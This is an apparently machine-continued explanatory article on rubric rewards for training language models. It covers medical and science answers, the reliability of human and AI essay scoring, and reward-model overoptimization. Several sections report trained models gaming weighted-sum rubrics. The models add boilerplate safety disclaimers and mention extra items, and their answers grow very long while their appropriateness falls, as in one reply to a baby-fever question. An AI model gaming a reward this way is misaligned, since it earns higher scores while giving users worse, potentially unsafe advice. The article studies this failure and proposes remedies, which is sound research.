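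Even when the judges worked without the rubric, their instructions named the qualities in the table and required them to rank a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. These instructions were in effect a second rubric covering what the first left out. The comparison is therefore a good test of what the first rubric omitted, but a less certain guide to what patients or doctors would prefer.

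The training judge still affected how much overall quality fell. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31.

### Criteria for including and criteria for avoiding

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause may be what the rubrics reward. They used an AI model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Inclusion criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. A typical one is "Lists at least three symptoms of X." Avoidance criteria, which reward an answer for leaving something out or for being correct, carried 8.6%. One example is "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria."

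This imbalance exists because an expert can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not all the ways an answer might mislead or ramble.

Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, where the share met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add the same disclaimer to almost any answer. The share rose much less for criteria that required a specific fact, from 21.1% to 33.7%.

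*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general argument for why omissions matter. In its model, a person cares about several qualities, but the reward covers only some of them, and an AI system has limited resources for improving them. If an omitted quality is above its minimum, the system can score higher by moving some resources from it to a rewarded quality. So if the system ever settles on a final result, every omitted quality must be at its minimum.

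Suppose an answer scores 5 on each of completeness, safety warnings, conciseness and relevance, for a total quality of 20. Suppose also that a budget limits the sum of the squares of the four scores to 100. If the reward covers only completeness and safety warnings, the answer with the highest reward scores about 7.1 on each of those and 0 on the other two. The reward rises from 10 to 14.1, while total quality falls from 20 to 14.1.

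A better judge wouldn't help here, because in the theoretical model the reward already measures completeness and safety warnings perfectly. But the argument depends on improving one quality at the expense of another. An AI model can sometimes make an answer both more accurate and more concise, and training usually stops long before any quality reaches its minimum.

Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence for this explanation is also only a correlation, because they didn't change the rubrics and retrain the model. They found smaller effects on HealthBench questions, where overall quality fell by 0.24 points, and they connect this to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give avoidance criteria 22.5% of the weight. But the model never trained on those rubrics, so they can't be why its answers deteriorated less.

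### Why a weighted sum favors easy criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to how the reward adds up the criteria. In a weighted sum, an answer that misses the most important decision can make up the lost points on other criteria.

If a model meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected reward is $\sum_i w_i p_i / \sum_i w_i$. Raising $p_i$ by ten percentage points therefore adds $0.1\,w_i/\sum_i w_i$, however difficult the criterion is. Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and two criteria have equal weight. One requires the answer to say when the baby needs emergency care, and the other requires a reminder to offer fluids. The model will probably learn to include the reminder first, because that takes one sentence it can already write, while the emergency criterion takes clinical judgment.

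The researchers checked this incentive before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. The table also gives the results for two grouped rewards that they designed as alternatives:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Original criteria in groups | Rewritten groups (ProRubric) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
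| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A paraphrase shouldn't affect the reward, so changes of about one point are probably noise. Under the weighted sum, deleting the key recommendation barely lowered the reward, while mentioning one more relevant item raised it by seven points, so an answer that did both would score higher than the original.

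Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for should have earned nothing, but it raised the medical reward by 22.7 points, three times as much as naming an item did. The material may have met some criteria by accident, or the judge may have given credit too freely. In the second case, the weighted sum isn't the only problem.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the weighted sum and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote to judge whether an answer gets the decision right for the particular user. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

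One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion requires that an emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

### Rewarding a whole group of criteria

The alternative reward, called ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A group counts only if the answer meets all of its criteria:

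$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $\tilde{w}_k$ is their total weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. If the answer fails any one criterion in the group, the whole product is 0.

To find the new incentive, suppose that the model meets each criterion independently. The chance of passing a group is then the product of the individual chances, so the benefit of improving one criterion depends on all the others in its group:

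$$\text{increase in expected reward} = \delta \times \frac{\tilde{w}_k}{W} \times \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

Here $\delta$ is the increase in the chance of meeting criterion $i$, $W$ is the total weight of all the groups, and the product covers the other criteria in group $k$.

Take a rubric with three equally weighted criteria in a single group. The last two columns give the increase in expected reward when the model becomes ten percentage points more likely to meet a criterion:

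| Criterion | Chance of meeting it now | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when the baby needs emergency care | 20% | 0.033 | 0.040 |
| Lists warning signs | 50% | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| Reminds the parent to offer fluids | 80% | 0.033 | 0.010 |

The grouped figure is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.040 for emergency care and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.010 for fluids. The weighted sum gives all three improvements equal credit, while the grouped reward gives the emergency advice four times as much credit as the fluids reminder. Within a group, improving on the criterion that the model is least likely to meet always raises the reward the most.

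But grouping can remove the reward for partial improvement. If the model never gave the emergency advice, improving on the other two criteria would earn nothing. When the researchers put the entire rubric into one group, all the sampled answers to a question got identical rewards about two thirds of the time, and the model can't learn from identical rewards.

ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, which describes something that makes the group fail regardless of what else the answer contains. This is meant to catch problems that no criterion mentions. In one training example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria, which ProRubric turns into four groups:

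| Group | Weight | The group fails if the answer, for example, |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing an emergency | 59 | presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | gives only harmless explanations |
| Tests to expect | 36 | doesn't outline the examination and scans |
| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon |

ProRubric still adds up the group scores, so points in one group can make up for points lost in another. An answer that told the user not to worry would lose the first group's points but could in principle still earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75%. The all-or-nothing rule for essential criteria in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* avoids this.

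### What the controls rule out

The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with several other rewards to see what made a difference. Most figures are averages over three training runs:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
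| Weighted sum, strong penalty for changing the model | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |

Length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness. Halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered only about one point. Adjusting the weights didn't help either, although the new ones tripled the value of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests.

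The penalty in the fifth row discourages the model from moving away from its untrained version. A strong penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the model from learning much. A milder penalty worked better with ProRubric, which scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. With the same mild penalty, the weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7.

The data don't seem to have caused the problem. When the researchers also trained the model to imitate a published set of answers, each the best of six according to its rubric, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage was about the same as with ProRubric. Using a rubric to choose examples therefore didn't do the damage that using it as a reward did. However, the imitating model lost 5.7 points on a medical exam, where ProRubric lost almost nothing.

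The main judge for these scores was DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Two other judges also found a fall in appropriateness under the weighted sum and a partial recovery under ProRubric, but they disagreed about the size:

| Judge | Untrained | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 20.3 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 75.9 |

Doubao-lite recorded the smallest fall, perhaps because it comes from the same model family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the fall it recorded is probably real, though its exact size is much less certain.

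These controls are good evidence that how a reward combines criteria matters, but they don't support strict grouping in particular. A single overall score for the unchanged rubric did as well as ProRubric, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' earlier finding that such a score worked best. Giving partial credit for each group also made little difference. The 2.3-point benefit of failure clauses could easily be chance, since ProRubric's results typically varied by about that much between runs.

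The experiment changed the judging as well as the arithmetic. For the weighted sum, the training judge gave a separate verdict on each criterion, but for ProRubric it read each group as a whole and gave one verdict. Reading criteria together may make a judge less likely to credit a passing mention. To separate that effect from the effect of grouping, the researchers would have needed to collect verdicts on the individual criteria and multiply them afterward.

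### Omission or addition

The two studies agree that training on these rubrics can make medical answers worse, but they disagree about why. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* replies that omission can't be the whole explanation, because the same criteria, word for word, do less damage when the reward groups them.

One of its own experiments, however, supports omission as an explanation. The researchers added a criterion for whether the answer addresses the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. Under the weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria did. Adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. Some improvement is unsurprising, since the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. Still, filling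 the gap and changing the aggregation seem to help largely independently of each other.

The added criterion had as much weight as an average ProRubric group, between a sixth and a third of the new total. Smaller additions may do little. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained a model on the same medical dataset as Mahmoud and colleagues and tried several repairs. GPT-5.4 then compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's, without using the rubrics:

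| Reward | Coverage | Preferred to untrained model | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on avoidance criteria | 36.4% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Same two qualities, judged sentence by sentence | 33.8% | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two general criteria were that everything in the answer be necessary and that everything be correct. They had almost no effect when added to a list that already averaged about 26 items. Checking each sentence for necessity and correctness worked much better, so adding a criterion for a missing quality isn't enough if the reward barely changes with that quality.

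FORK, Ryu and colleagues' own method, checks each sentence for correctness and works out whether it is necessary from the criteria it helps to meet. If three sentences all help to meet the same criterion, each gets a third of the credit, so repetition earns little. The share of sentences that are both necessary and correct is the answer's precision. FORK combines precision with coverage using their harmonic mean:

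$$R = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{coverage}}{\text{precision} + \text{coverage}}$$

The harmonic mean of coverage and precision is 0.32 for an answer with 80% coverage and 20% precision, and 0.50 for one with 50% of each. A simple average would give both answers 0.50, because the first answer's high coverage would offset its padding.

Ryu and colleagues also trained a model with the simple average. Precision was slightly higher than with the harmonic mean (55.3% versus 53.2%), but coverage was lower (26.2% versus 32.5%). The model did give up coverage for precision, and its answers stayed focused. This favors the omission explanation, because a plain sum didn't produce padded answers once precision made up half of the reward.

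AI judges made all of these comparisons, and they don't always agree on what makes an answer better overall. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges who saw no rubric compared the untrained model with the one trained on a weighted sum. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they could decide. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges disagreed about whether the added completeness was worth the lost focus. The same two judges also disagree about whether ProRubric's medical answers are better than the untrained model's.

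Even with ProRubric, appropriateness was 17 points lower than before training. This is probably partly because the reward still adds up the groups, so extra material can still raise it. The trained model's answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. Grouping the original criteria helped much less in science than in medicine, and in writing, appropriateness rose even under the weighted sum. Both the rubrics and the tasks differ between subjects, so these results can't show which explains the differences.

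### How structure depends on the judge

Grouping also makes a reward more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge is right about each criterion 90% of the time and its errors are independent, an answer that meets all eight criteria in a group will pass only 43% of the time. Under a weighted sum, the same answer would earn about 90% of the credit on average.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that strict rules can do worse than a plain sum. The paper marked some criteria as prerequisites for others. For example, an answer shouldn't get much credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. On a set of HealthBench questions, removing all credit when a prerequisite failed scored 54.6, compared with 56.7 for the plain sum. Reducing credit according to how likely the prerequisite was to hold scored 62.9.

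Suppose a judge gives a 90% chance that an answer uses evidence well but only a 10% chance that its facts are right. The plain sum counts the evidence criterion as 0.90, and a strict rule counts it as 0. Lv and colleagues' method keeps a fifth of the credit if a strong prerequisite fails, so it gives 0.90 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20), or about 0.25. Because HealthBench is itself scored from a rubric, a higher score there doesn't show that the answers were better overall.

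The judge can also change how much each criterion counts. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give each criterion a continuous score. Suppose such a judge gives an average score of 0.9 to answers that meet one criterion and 0.1 to answers that don't, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another criterion. The first criterion then has four times as much influence, even if the rubric weights them equally. But when Fan and colleagues used the true labels to give every criterion equal influence, the share of answer sets that one judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This happened partly because widening a small gap between met and unmet scores also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion.

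Changing the weights cannot fix a criterion whose wording lets the judge credit content that the answer lacks. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers from training and deleted everything that met a particular criterion, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. For example, if a criterion requires only that the answer "considers the patient's location," a remark that guidelines differ by region can earn credit, even though the answer was supposed to ask where the patient lives.

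## Whether conventions are scored more reliably than other traits

Markers seem much less likely to disagree about a misplaced semicolon than about a criterion like "considers the patient's location." Conventions may therefore have held up in the essay-editing experiment simply because markers agree about them and disagree about ideas, organization and style. Pan and colleagues didn't report how much their readers agreed, so the evidence for this difference has to come from other essays, and it is mixed.

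### Agreement between human raters

Evidence from Australia's national writing test supports the premise that conventions are scored more reliably than other traits. In *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program*, Lazendic, Justus and Rabinowitz had two groups of experienced markers score students' essays from 2015 on the test's ten criteria. QWK between the groups was 0.73–0.77 for punctuation and 0.61–0.67 for ideas, depending on the prompt. Both criteria are scored from 0 to 5, so scale length can't explain the difference. The two scores differed by more than a point on 2% of the younger students' stories for punctuation and 5% for ideas.

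Exact agreement can rank the traits differently. The markers gave the same cohesion score to 71% of those stories and the same punctuation score to 61%, but QWK for cohesion was only 0.56. About 70% of the stories got a 2 for cohesion, so many of the matches could have happened by chance.

The mix of ages may have raised the reliability of the punctuation scores. Children in Years 3, 5 and 7, roughly 8 to 13 years old, all received the same prompt, and reliability tends to be higher when writers differ more. But the scores for ideas were almost as spread out, so the mix of ages can't be the whole reason punctuation was scored more reliably.

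Other essays don't show the same advantage for conventions. *ICLE++* (Li and Ng, 2024) presents 1,006 persuasive essays by university students learning English, which trained undergraduates scored on ten traits. The Smarter Balanced tests, which several US states share, give schoolchildren's essays separate scores for conventions, evidence and organization. Cambium Assessment's *Hawai‘i Smarter Balanced Assessments 2023–2024 Technical Report* reports rater agreement for all the participating states combined.

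Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, studied 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in a second language. Andrade-Lotero, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation*, had four specialists score 225 middle-school responses. The second study left out conventions, but its results show how much agreement on organization can vary.

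The table gives QWK between human raters. The ranges cover different prompts in the Australian test, grades in Smarter Balanced, and pairs of raters in the graduate study.

| Essays | Conventions | Ideas or evidence | Organization | Scale | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian national test | Punctuation 0.73–0.77, spelling 0.68–0.73 | 0.61–0.67 | 0.62–0.73 | Punctuation and ideas 0–5, spelling 0–6, organization 0–4 | Experienced test markers |
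| Smarter Balanced | 0.66–0.72 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.72–0.79 | Conventions 0–2, others 1–4 | Trained professional raters |
| University English learners | 0.70 | 0.71 (persuasiveness) | 0.71 | 1–4 in half points | Six trained undergraduates |
| Graduate literature reviews | 0.24–0.36 (grammar) | 0.11–0.43 | 0.12–0.36 | 1–10 | Three people with experience in English teaching |
| Middle-school responses | Not scored | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0–3 for the parts of each trait | Four subject specialists |

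In the university essays, conventions (which Li and Ng call technical quality) ranked fifth of the ten traits by QWK, but all ten scored between 0.66 and 0.72, so the order means little. Li and Ng suggest that people agree about organization because they share an idea of what a well-organized essay looks like, such as an introduction, three paragraphs with one point each, and a conclusion. Park and Han's Korean readers also agreed most about organization.

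The raters' scores for thesis clarity and for keeping to the assigned topic differed by more than half a point on about 20% of essays, compared with 10% for technical quality. But much of this disagreement came from gaps in the rubric, which left unclear whether a clear but unstated thesis could score well and whether an essay had to address both halves of a two-part question. The raters later agreed on how to handle each case.

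In the Smarter Balanced figures, conventions have a lower quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) than organization, mostly because of the scale. In grade 11, the two raters disagreed about equally often, on 27.5% of conventions scores and 26.6% of organization scores. They always differed by one point, so the average squared disagreement was 0.275 for conventions and 0.266 for organization. Organization scores are more spread out, so chance alone would have produced a larger average disagreement for organization, about 1.27 compared with 0.89 for conventions. QWK is then 1 − 0.275/0.89 = 0.69 for conventions and 1 − 0.266/1.27 = 0.79 for organization.

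Conventions still aren't scored more reliably than other traits. Raters choose among only three possible scores for conventions, rather than four, so one would expect more exact matches, but there were hardly any more. The raters' employer, Measurement Incorporated, also lists conventions among the difficult areas and gives raters extra guidance on them.

Raters never differed by more than one point because the company has essays rescored when two raters are further apart. On the 0–2 scale, this removes only pairs of 0 and 2. On the 1–4 scale, it removes pairs of 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and 1 and 4, so it may inflate the figures for organization more than those for conventions.

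How raters work seems to matter more than which trait they score. For students in grades 6 to 8, Smarter Balanced raters reached a QWK of 0.73–0.77 on organization. The four specialists in Andrade-Lotero and colleagues' study reached 0.34 on nearly the same trait with students of about the same age. Smarter Balanced raters train for up to five days, must pass a qualifying test, and keep scoring benchmark essays so that supervisors can check their accuracy. The specialists scored responses to 45 prompts mixed together, using software that couldn't show the prompt beside the response.

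The same specialists agreed much more closely on narrower questions, with a QWK of 0.67 for the introduction and 0.68 for the conclusion. They agreed especially often that a response had neither. A developer could probably get more reliable scores for organization by asking about its parts.

Agreement in the graduate study was low on nearly every criterion. Grammar had an average QWK of 0.29 across the three pairs of raters, ranking fourth of the nine criteria. But the raters' grammar scores were within a point of each other 79% of the time on average, more often than for any other criterion. The writers were advanced, with an average English level of about 7 on the nine-band IELTS test, and most of their grammar scores fell between 6 and 9. When essays differ so little in quality, one-point disagreements are enough to produce a low QWK.

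Even a single rater's scores can vary. One rater accidentally scored the same review twice, four days apart, and changed four of the nine scores by a point.

### How spelling and grammar affect scores for ideas

When human raters agree closely about ideas, they may partly be agreeing about spelling, because they are subject to the halo effect too. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) tested this in *Reliability and Validity of Rubrics for Assessment through Writing* by writing two answers to a social science question. One had clean grammar and spelling but didn't fully answer the question, while the other answered every part but contained many errors. Mechanics influenced raters' scores more than content did, even when the raters used a rubric.

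A halo can make scores look more reliable. Suppose that real differences in ideas contribute a variance of 1 to the scores for ideas, and rating error also contributes 1. Reliability is 1/(1+1) = 0.50. Now suppose that both raters also give higher scores for ideas to essays with clean grammar, which adds another variance of 1. Because both raters share this influence, it counts as agreement, and the apparent reliability rises to (1+1)/(1+1+1) = 0.67, even though the scores now measure ideas less well.

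Large tests leave room for a halo effect. According to the California Department of Education's report on its 2024–25 tests, a single rater gives each Smarter Balanced essay all three trait scores. In the 2023–24 figures, the QWKs for evidence and organization are within 0.01 of each other in every grade. This could happen if raters formed a single impression and entered it twice, but also if the two traits were equally hard to score, so the figures are only weak evidence of a halo effect.

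The same effect may have influenced the human readers in the essay-editing experiment. Their scores for depth, details and style improved with GPT-3.5's first revision, which also made the prose cleaner. Some of that improvement could have been a halo effect from better grammar. Later drafts had few errors left to fix, so they had less to gain from that effect.

### Agreement between human raters and AI judges

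AI judges can disagree with people most about the traits that seem easiest to check. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) had five open models score three collections of student essays without training them on human scores. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (2024) agreed most closely with people. On ELLIPSE, a collection of 6,482 essays by English learners scored from 1 to 5 in half points, its QWK with human scores was only 0.22 for conventions, and its scores averaged about a point too low. For cohesion, QWK was 0.57.

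The model's QWK for organization was 0.39, but that figure comes from another collection, DREsS, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.22 for conventions. In DREsS, QWK was higher for language, the trait that covers grammar and vocabulary, than for organization, at 0.46.

Harshness explains much of the low agreement on conventions. When two raters' scores are compared over many essays, QWK is equivalent to:

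$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2\,\text{cov}}{s_h^2 + s_a^2 + d^2}$$

Here cov is the covariance of the human and AI scores, which measures how much they rise and fall together. $s_h$ and $s_a$ are their respective standard deviations, and $d$ is the average difference between them. If the judge takes a point off every essay, only $d$ changes. For conventions in ELLIPSE, $s_h^2 + s_a^2$ is about 0.81 and $d^2$ is about 1.10. If $d$ were zero, QWK would be 0.22 × (0.81 + 1.10)/0.81, or about 0.52.

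The last column of the table applies this correction to the figures that Kucia and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Collection and trait | QWK | Average difference from human score | QWK without that difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE, cohesion | 0.57 | −0.12 | 0.58 |
| ELLIPSE, conventions | 0.22 | −1.05 | 0.52 |
| ELLIPSE, grammar | 0.20 | −1.04 | 0.49 |
| DREsS, language | 0.46 | −0.50 | 0.56 |
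| DREsS, organization | 0.39 | −0.24 | 0.41 |
| DREsS, content | 0.39 | +0.18 | 0.40 |

These corrected values are approximate, and a real correction would work less well because scores are rounded and can't go beyond the ends of the scale. Still, they suggest that the model could rank the ELLIPSE essays on conventions nearly as well as on cohesion. In DREsS, it ranked essays better on language than on organization or content. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating such differences from a small set of human-scored essays and correcting for them. On ELLIPSE, five essays were usually enough to detect the harshness, but measuring it accurately would take more.

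Kucia and colleagues think the model scores mainly on formal correctness, while people are more lenient if they can follow what the writer means. They also point out that they didn't tell the model the writers were learners, so it may have scored them against the English of a native speaker. They didn't test either explanation. Giving the model the full rubric instead of just the trait names hardly helped, since its conventions scores were still 1.03 points too low.

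A strict error count can also rank essays differently from a human reader. Suppose one 300-word essay has twelve missing articles, as in "she went to shop," but every sentence is clear. Another of the same length has four errors, each of which makes a sentence impossible to understand. The second essay gets the better score from the count, but a reader may well score the first higher for conventions. Raising or lowering every score by the same amount wouldn't remove that disagreement.

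Human raters don't seem to score grammar by counting errors. In the graduate study, one rater noted an average of 5.3 grammar problems per review in their comments and another noted only 1.4, but their average grammar scores were nearly the same, at 7.2 and 7.3 out of 10. The two raters didn't score exactly the same set of reviews, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference in the number of problems.

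Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B score the reviews, and told the models that the reviews were written in the writers' second language. The models' average grammar scores ranged from 5.7 to 7.8, depending on the model and how the researchers asked the questions, while the human averages were 7.2 to 7.7. The models were much harsher about connecting words such as "however," with averages of 4.5 to 6.0, compared with 7.2 to 8.1 for people. Agreement between models and people, measured by QWK, was 0.03–0.43 for grammar and 0.01–0.09 for connecting words.

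AI judges therefore don't always score conventions harshly. Telling the models about the writers may have led them to score grammar more leniently, but these writers were also more advanced than many of the learners in ELLIPSE.

A program trained on human marks can reproduce human scores less often for conventions than for ideas. Lazendic and colleagues trained one on the marks of the Australian test's most senior markers. On one persuasive prompt, it gave the same punctuation score as those markers on 53% of essays, while another group of experienced markers did so on 59%. For ideas, the program gave the same score on 67% of essays and the other group on 57%.

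AI judges can also be consistent without agreeing with people. Andrade-Lotero and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score every middle-school response ten times, and its scores typically varied by less than 0.3 points. But when people gave a response the lowest score for its introduction, GPT-4o mini did the same only 9% of the time, and for conclusions only 14% of the time. The human specialists agreed most strongly on these cases.

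A model that judges one kind of text well may not judge another well. GPT-OSS-120B was the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical and science experiments, but on ELLIPSE its average QWK with human scores was no higher than 0.10, and its scores were about 1.5 points too low.

In a broader review, *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 65 studies and found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97. When a study reported several traits, they recorded only the range, so their results can't show whether AI judges score conventions more reliably than other traits. They point out that low agreement may come from poor human ratings and not from the AI judge. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, and current models may be better at following a human standard.

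### Why a checkable trait can have unreliable scores

The claim that conventions are scored more reliably than other traits holds best in the Australian test, where experienced markers scored spelling and punctuation separately on long scales and students varied widely in their mastery of both. It fails for Smarter Balanced and the university essays, where conventions were scored no more reliably than organization. It also fails for Llama 3.1 70B on ELLIPSE if the judge's scores are not corrected.

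Part of the reason is that an individual error is easier to check than a score for conventions. Raters can usually use a style guide to check whether a semicolon is wrong, but not to decide whether an essay with nine small errors deserves a 1 or a 2. They have to judge how much each error matters, and they may miss some. A rubric can remove much of that judgment by specifying how error counts convert to scores, as the Korean rubric did when it gave full marks for fewer than one error per 100 words. Some conventions traits also include qualities that can't be checked against a style guide, such as variety in sentence length and type, which was part of the grammar criterion in the graduate study.

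A criterion is checkable if a rule can settle whether an essay meets it, but how reliably it is scored also depends on the essays, the scale and the raters. When nearly every essay is free of spelling mistakes, as AI-written essays often are, spelling is still just as checkable, but scores have almost no real differences to measure.

Raters can score a trait that needs judgment reliably when they learn it from the same examples and the essays differ enough for those examples to distinguish them, as with organization in Smarter Balanced. Their agreement shows that they apply a similar standard, but that standard could be a shared preference for five-paragraph essays or clean grammar. If raters disagree on a checkable criterion, someone can look up the rule and find out who was wrong. Two raters who disagree about an essay's depth can only discuss it, average their scores or agree on a new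 rule.

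## What reliability predicts when a generator optimizes a score

If a judge's errors are random, a developer can use its reliability on ordinary essays to estimate how much better the highest-scoring draft really is. The estimated improvement is smaller than the score suggests but never negative, so reliability can't explain why writing sometimes gets worse while its score goes up.

### How much of a high score is real

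Classical test theory, the simplest standard account of measurement error, treats an observed score $X$ as a true score $T$ plus an error $E$:

$$X = T + E$$

The true score is the average that a text would get if the marking could be repeated many times. In this notation, reliability is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

The theory assumes that errors average zero over any group of essays. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, add an exception for groups selected by their observed scores. Optimization selects texts for high observed scores, so the errors in the selected texts are positive on average.

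Kelley's formula estimates the true score of an essay from its observed score. The best straight-line prediction of $T$ from $X$ has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of $X$. Because error is unrelated to the true score, the covariance of $T$ and $X$ is just the variance of $T$. The slope is therefore $\sigma_T^2/\sigma_X^2$, which is the reliability. The line passes through the mean $\mu$, so

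$$\hat{T} = \mu + \rho\,(X - \mu)$$

If essays average 6 and one scores 9, its expected true score is 8.4 at a reliability of 0.8 and 7.2 at a reliability of 0.4. In *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, Brennan (2012) warns against mixing the formula behind these estimates with the rest of classical test theory, because the formula starts from a known observed score, and the theory's usual assumption about errors fails in that case. But a known observed score is the right starting point for a draft that was selected for its score.

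Suppose a generator writes 16 drafts and a judge scores them, with true scores and errors both normally distributed. On average, the highest score is about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The expected true gain, in the same units, is about 1.41 if the judge's reliability is 0.8 and about 0.71 if it is 0.4. At 0.4, more than half of the apparent improvement comes from errors in the judge's scores.

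Those figures are in standard deviations of the observed scores, which exaggerates the difference between two judges who read the same drafts. The noisier judge's scores are more spread out, so each of its standard deviations covers more points. Measured in standard deviations of true quality, the gain is $1.77\sqrt{\rho}$, or 1.58 for the more reliable judge and 1.12 for the noisier one. Halving the reliability therefore reduces the gain in true quality by about 30%.

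A bigger problem is that reliability drops when texts are more alike, as 16 drafts by one model on one topic probably will be. If student essays have a true variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, their reliability is 0.8. If the drafts have the same error variance but a true variance of only 0.5, their reliability is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. The highest-scoring draft then scores about 2.2 points above average, but its true quality is only about 0.7 points above average. A developer who used the reliability for student essays would have expected a gain of 1.7 points.

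Lee and Harris point out that the standard error of measurement, the typical size of an error in points, depends much less on who takes the test than reliability does. In this example it is 1 point for both groups. To forecast reliability for the drafts, a developer should therefore use the same standard error and calculate a new reliability.

### Why random error doesn't make writing worse

Reliability can't be negative, so the line in Kelley's formula never slopes downward. Independent, normally distributed error can therefore shrink the expected true gain from selection but can't make it negative. Choosing the best of 1,000 drafts inflates the score more than choosing the best of 16, but it also raises the expected true gain, from 0.71 to about 1.30 at a reliability of 0.4.

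Real quality does fall in some experiments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the classic demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They couldn't afford enough human ratings, so they used a large reward model's score as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimized a generator against the smaller models by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n selection from up to 60,000 answers. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

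For best-of-n selection, the true score followed this curve:

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the generator usually writes. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast quality improves at first and how soon the improvement reverses. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$.

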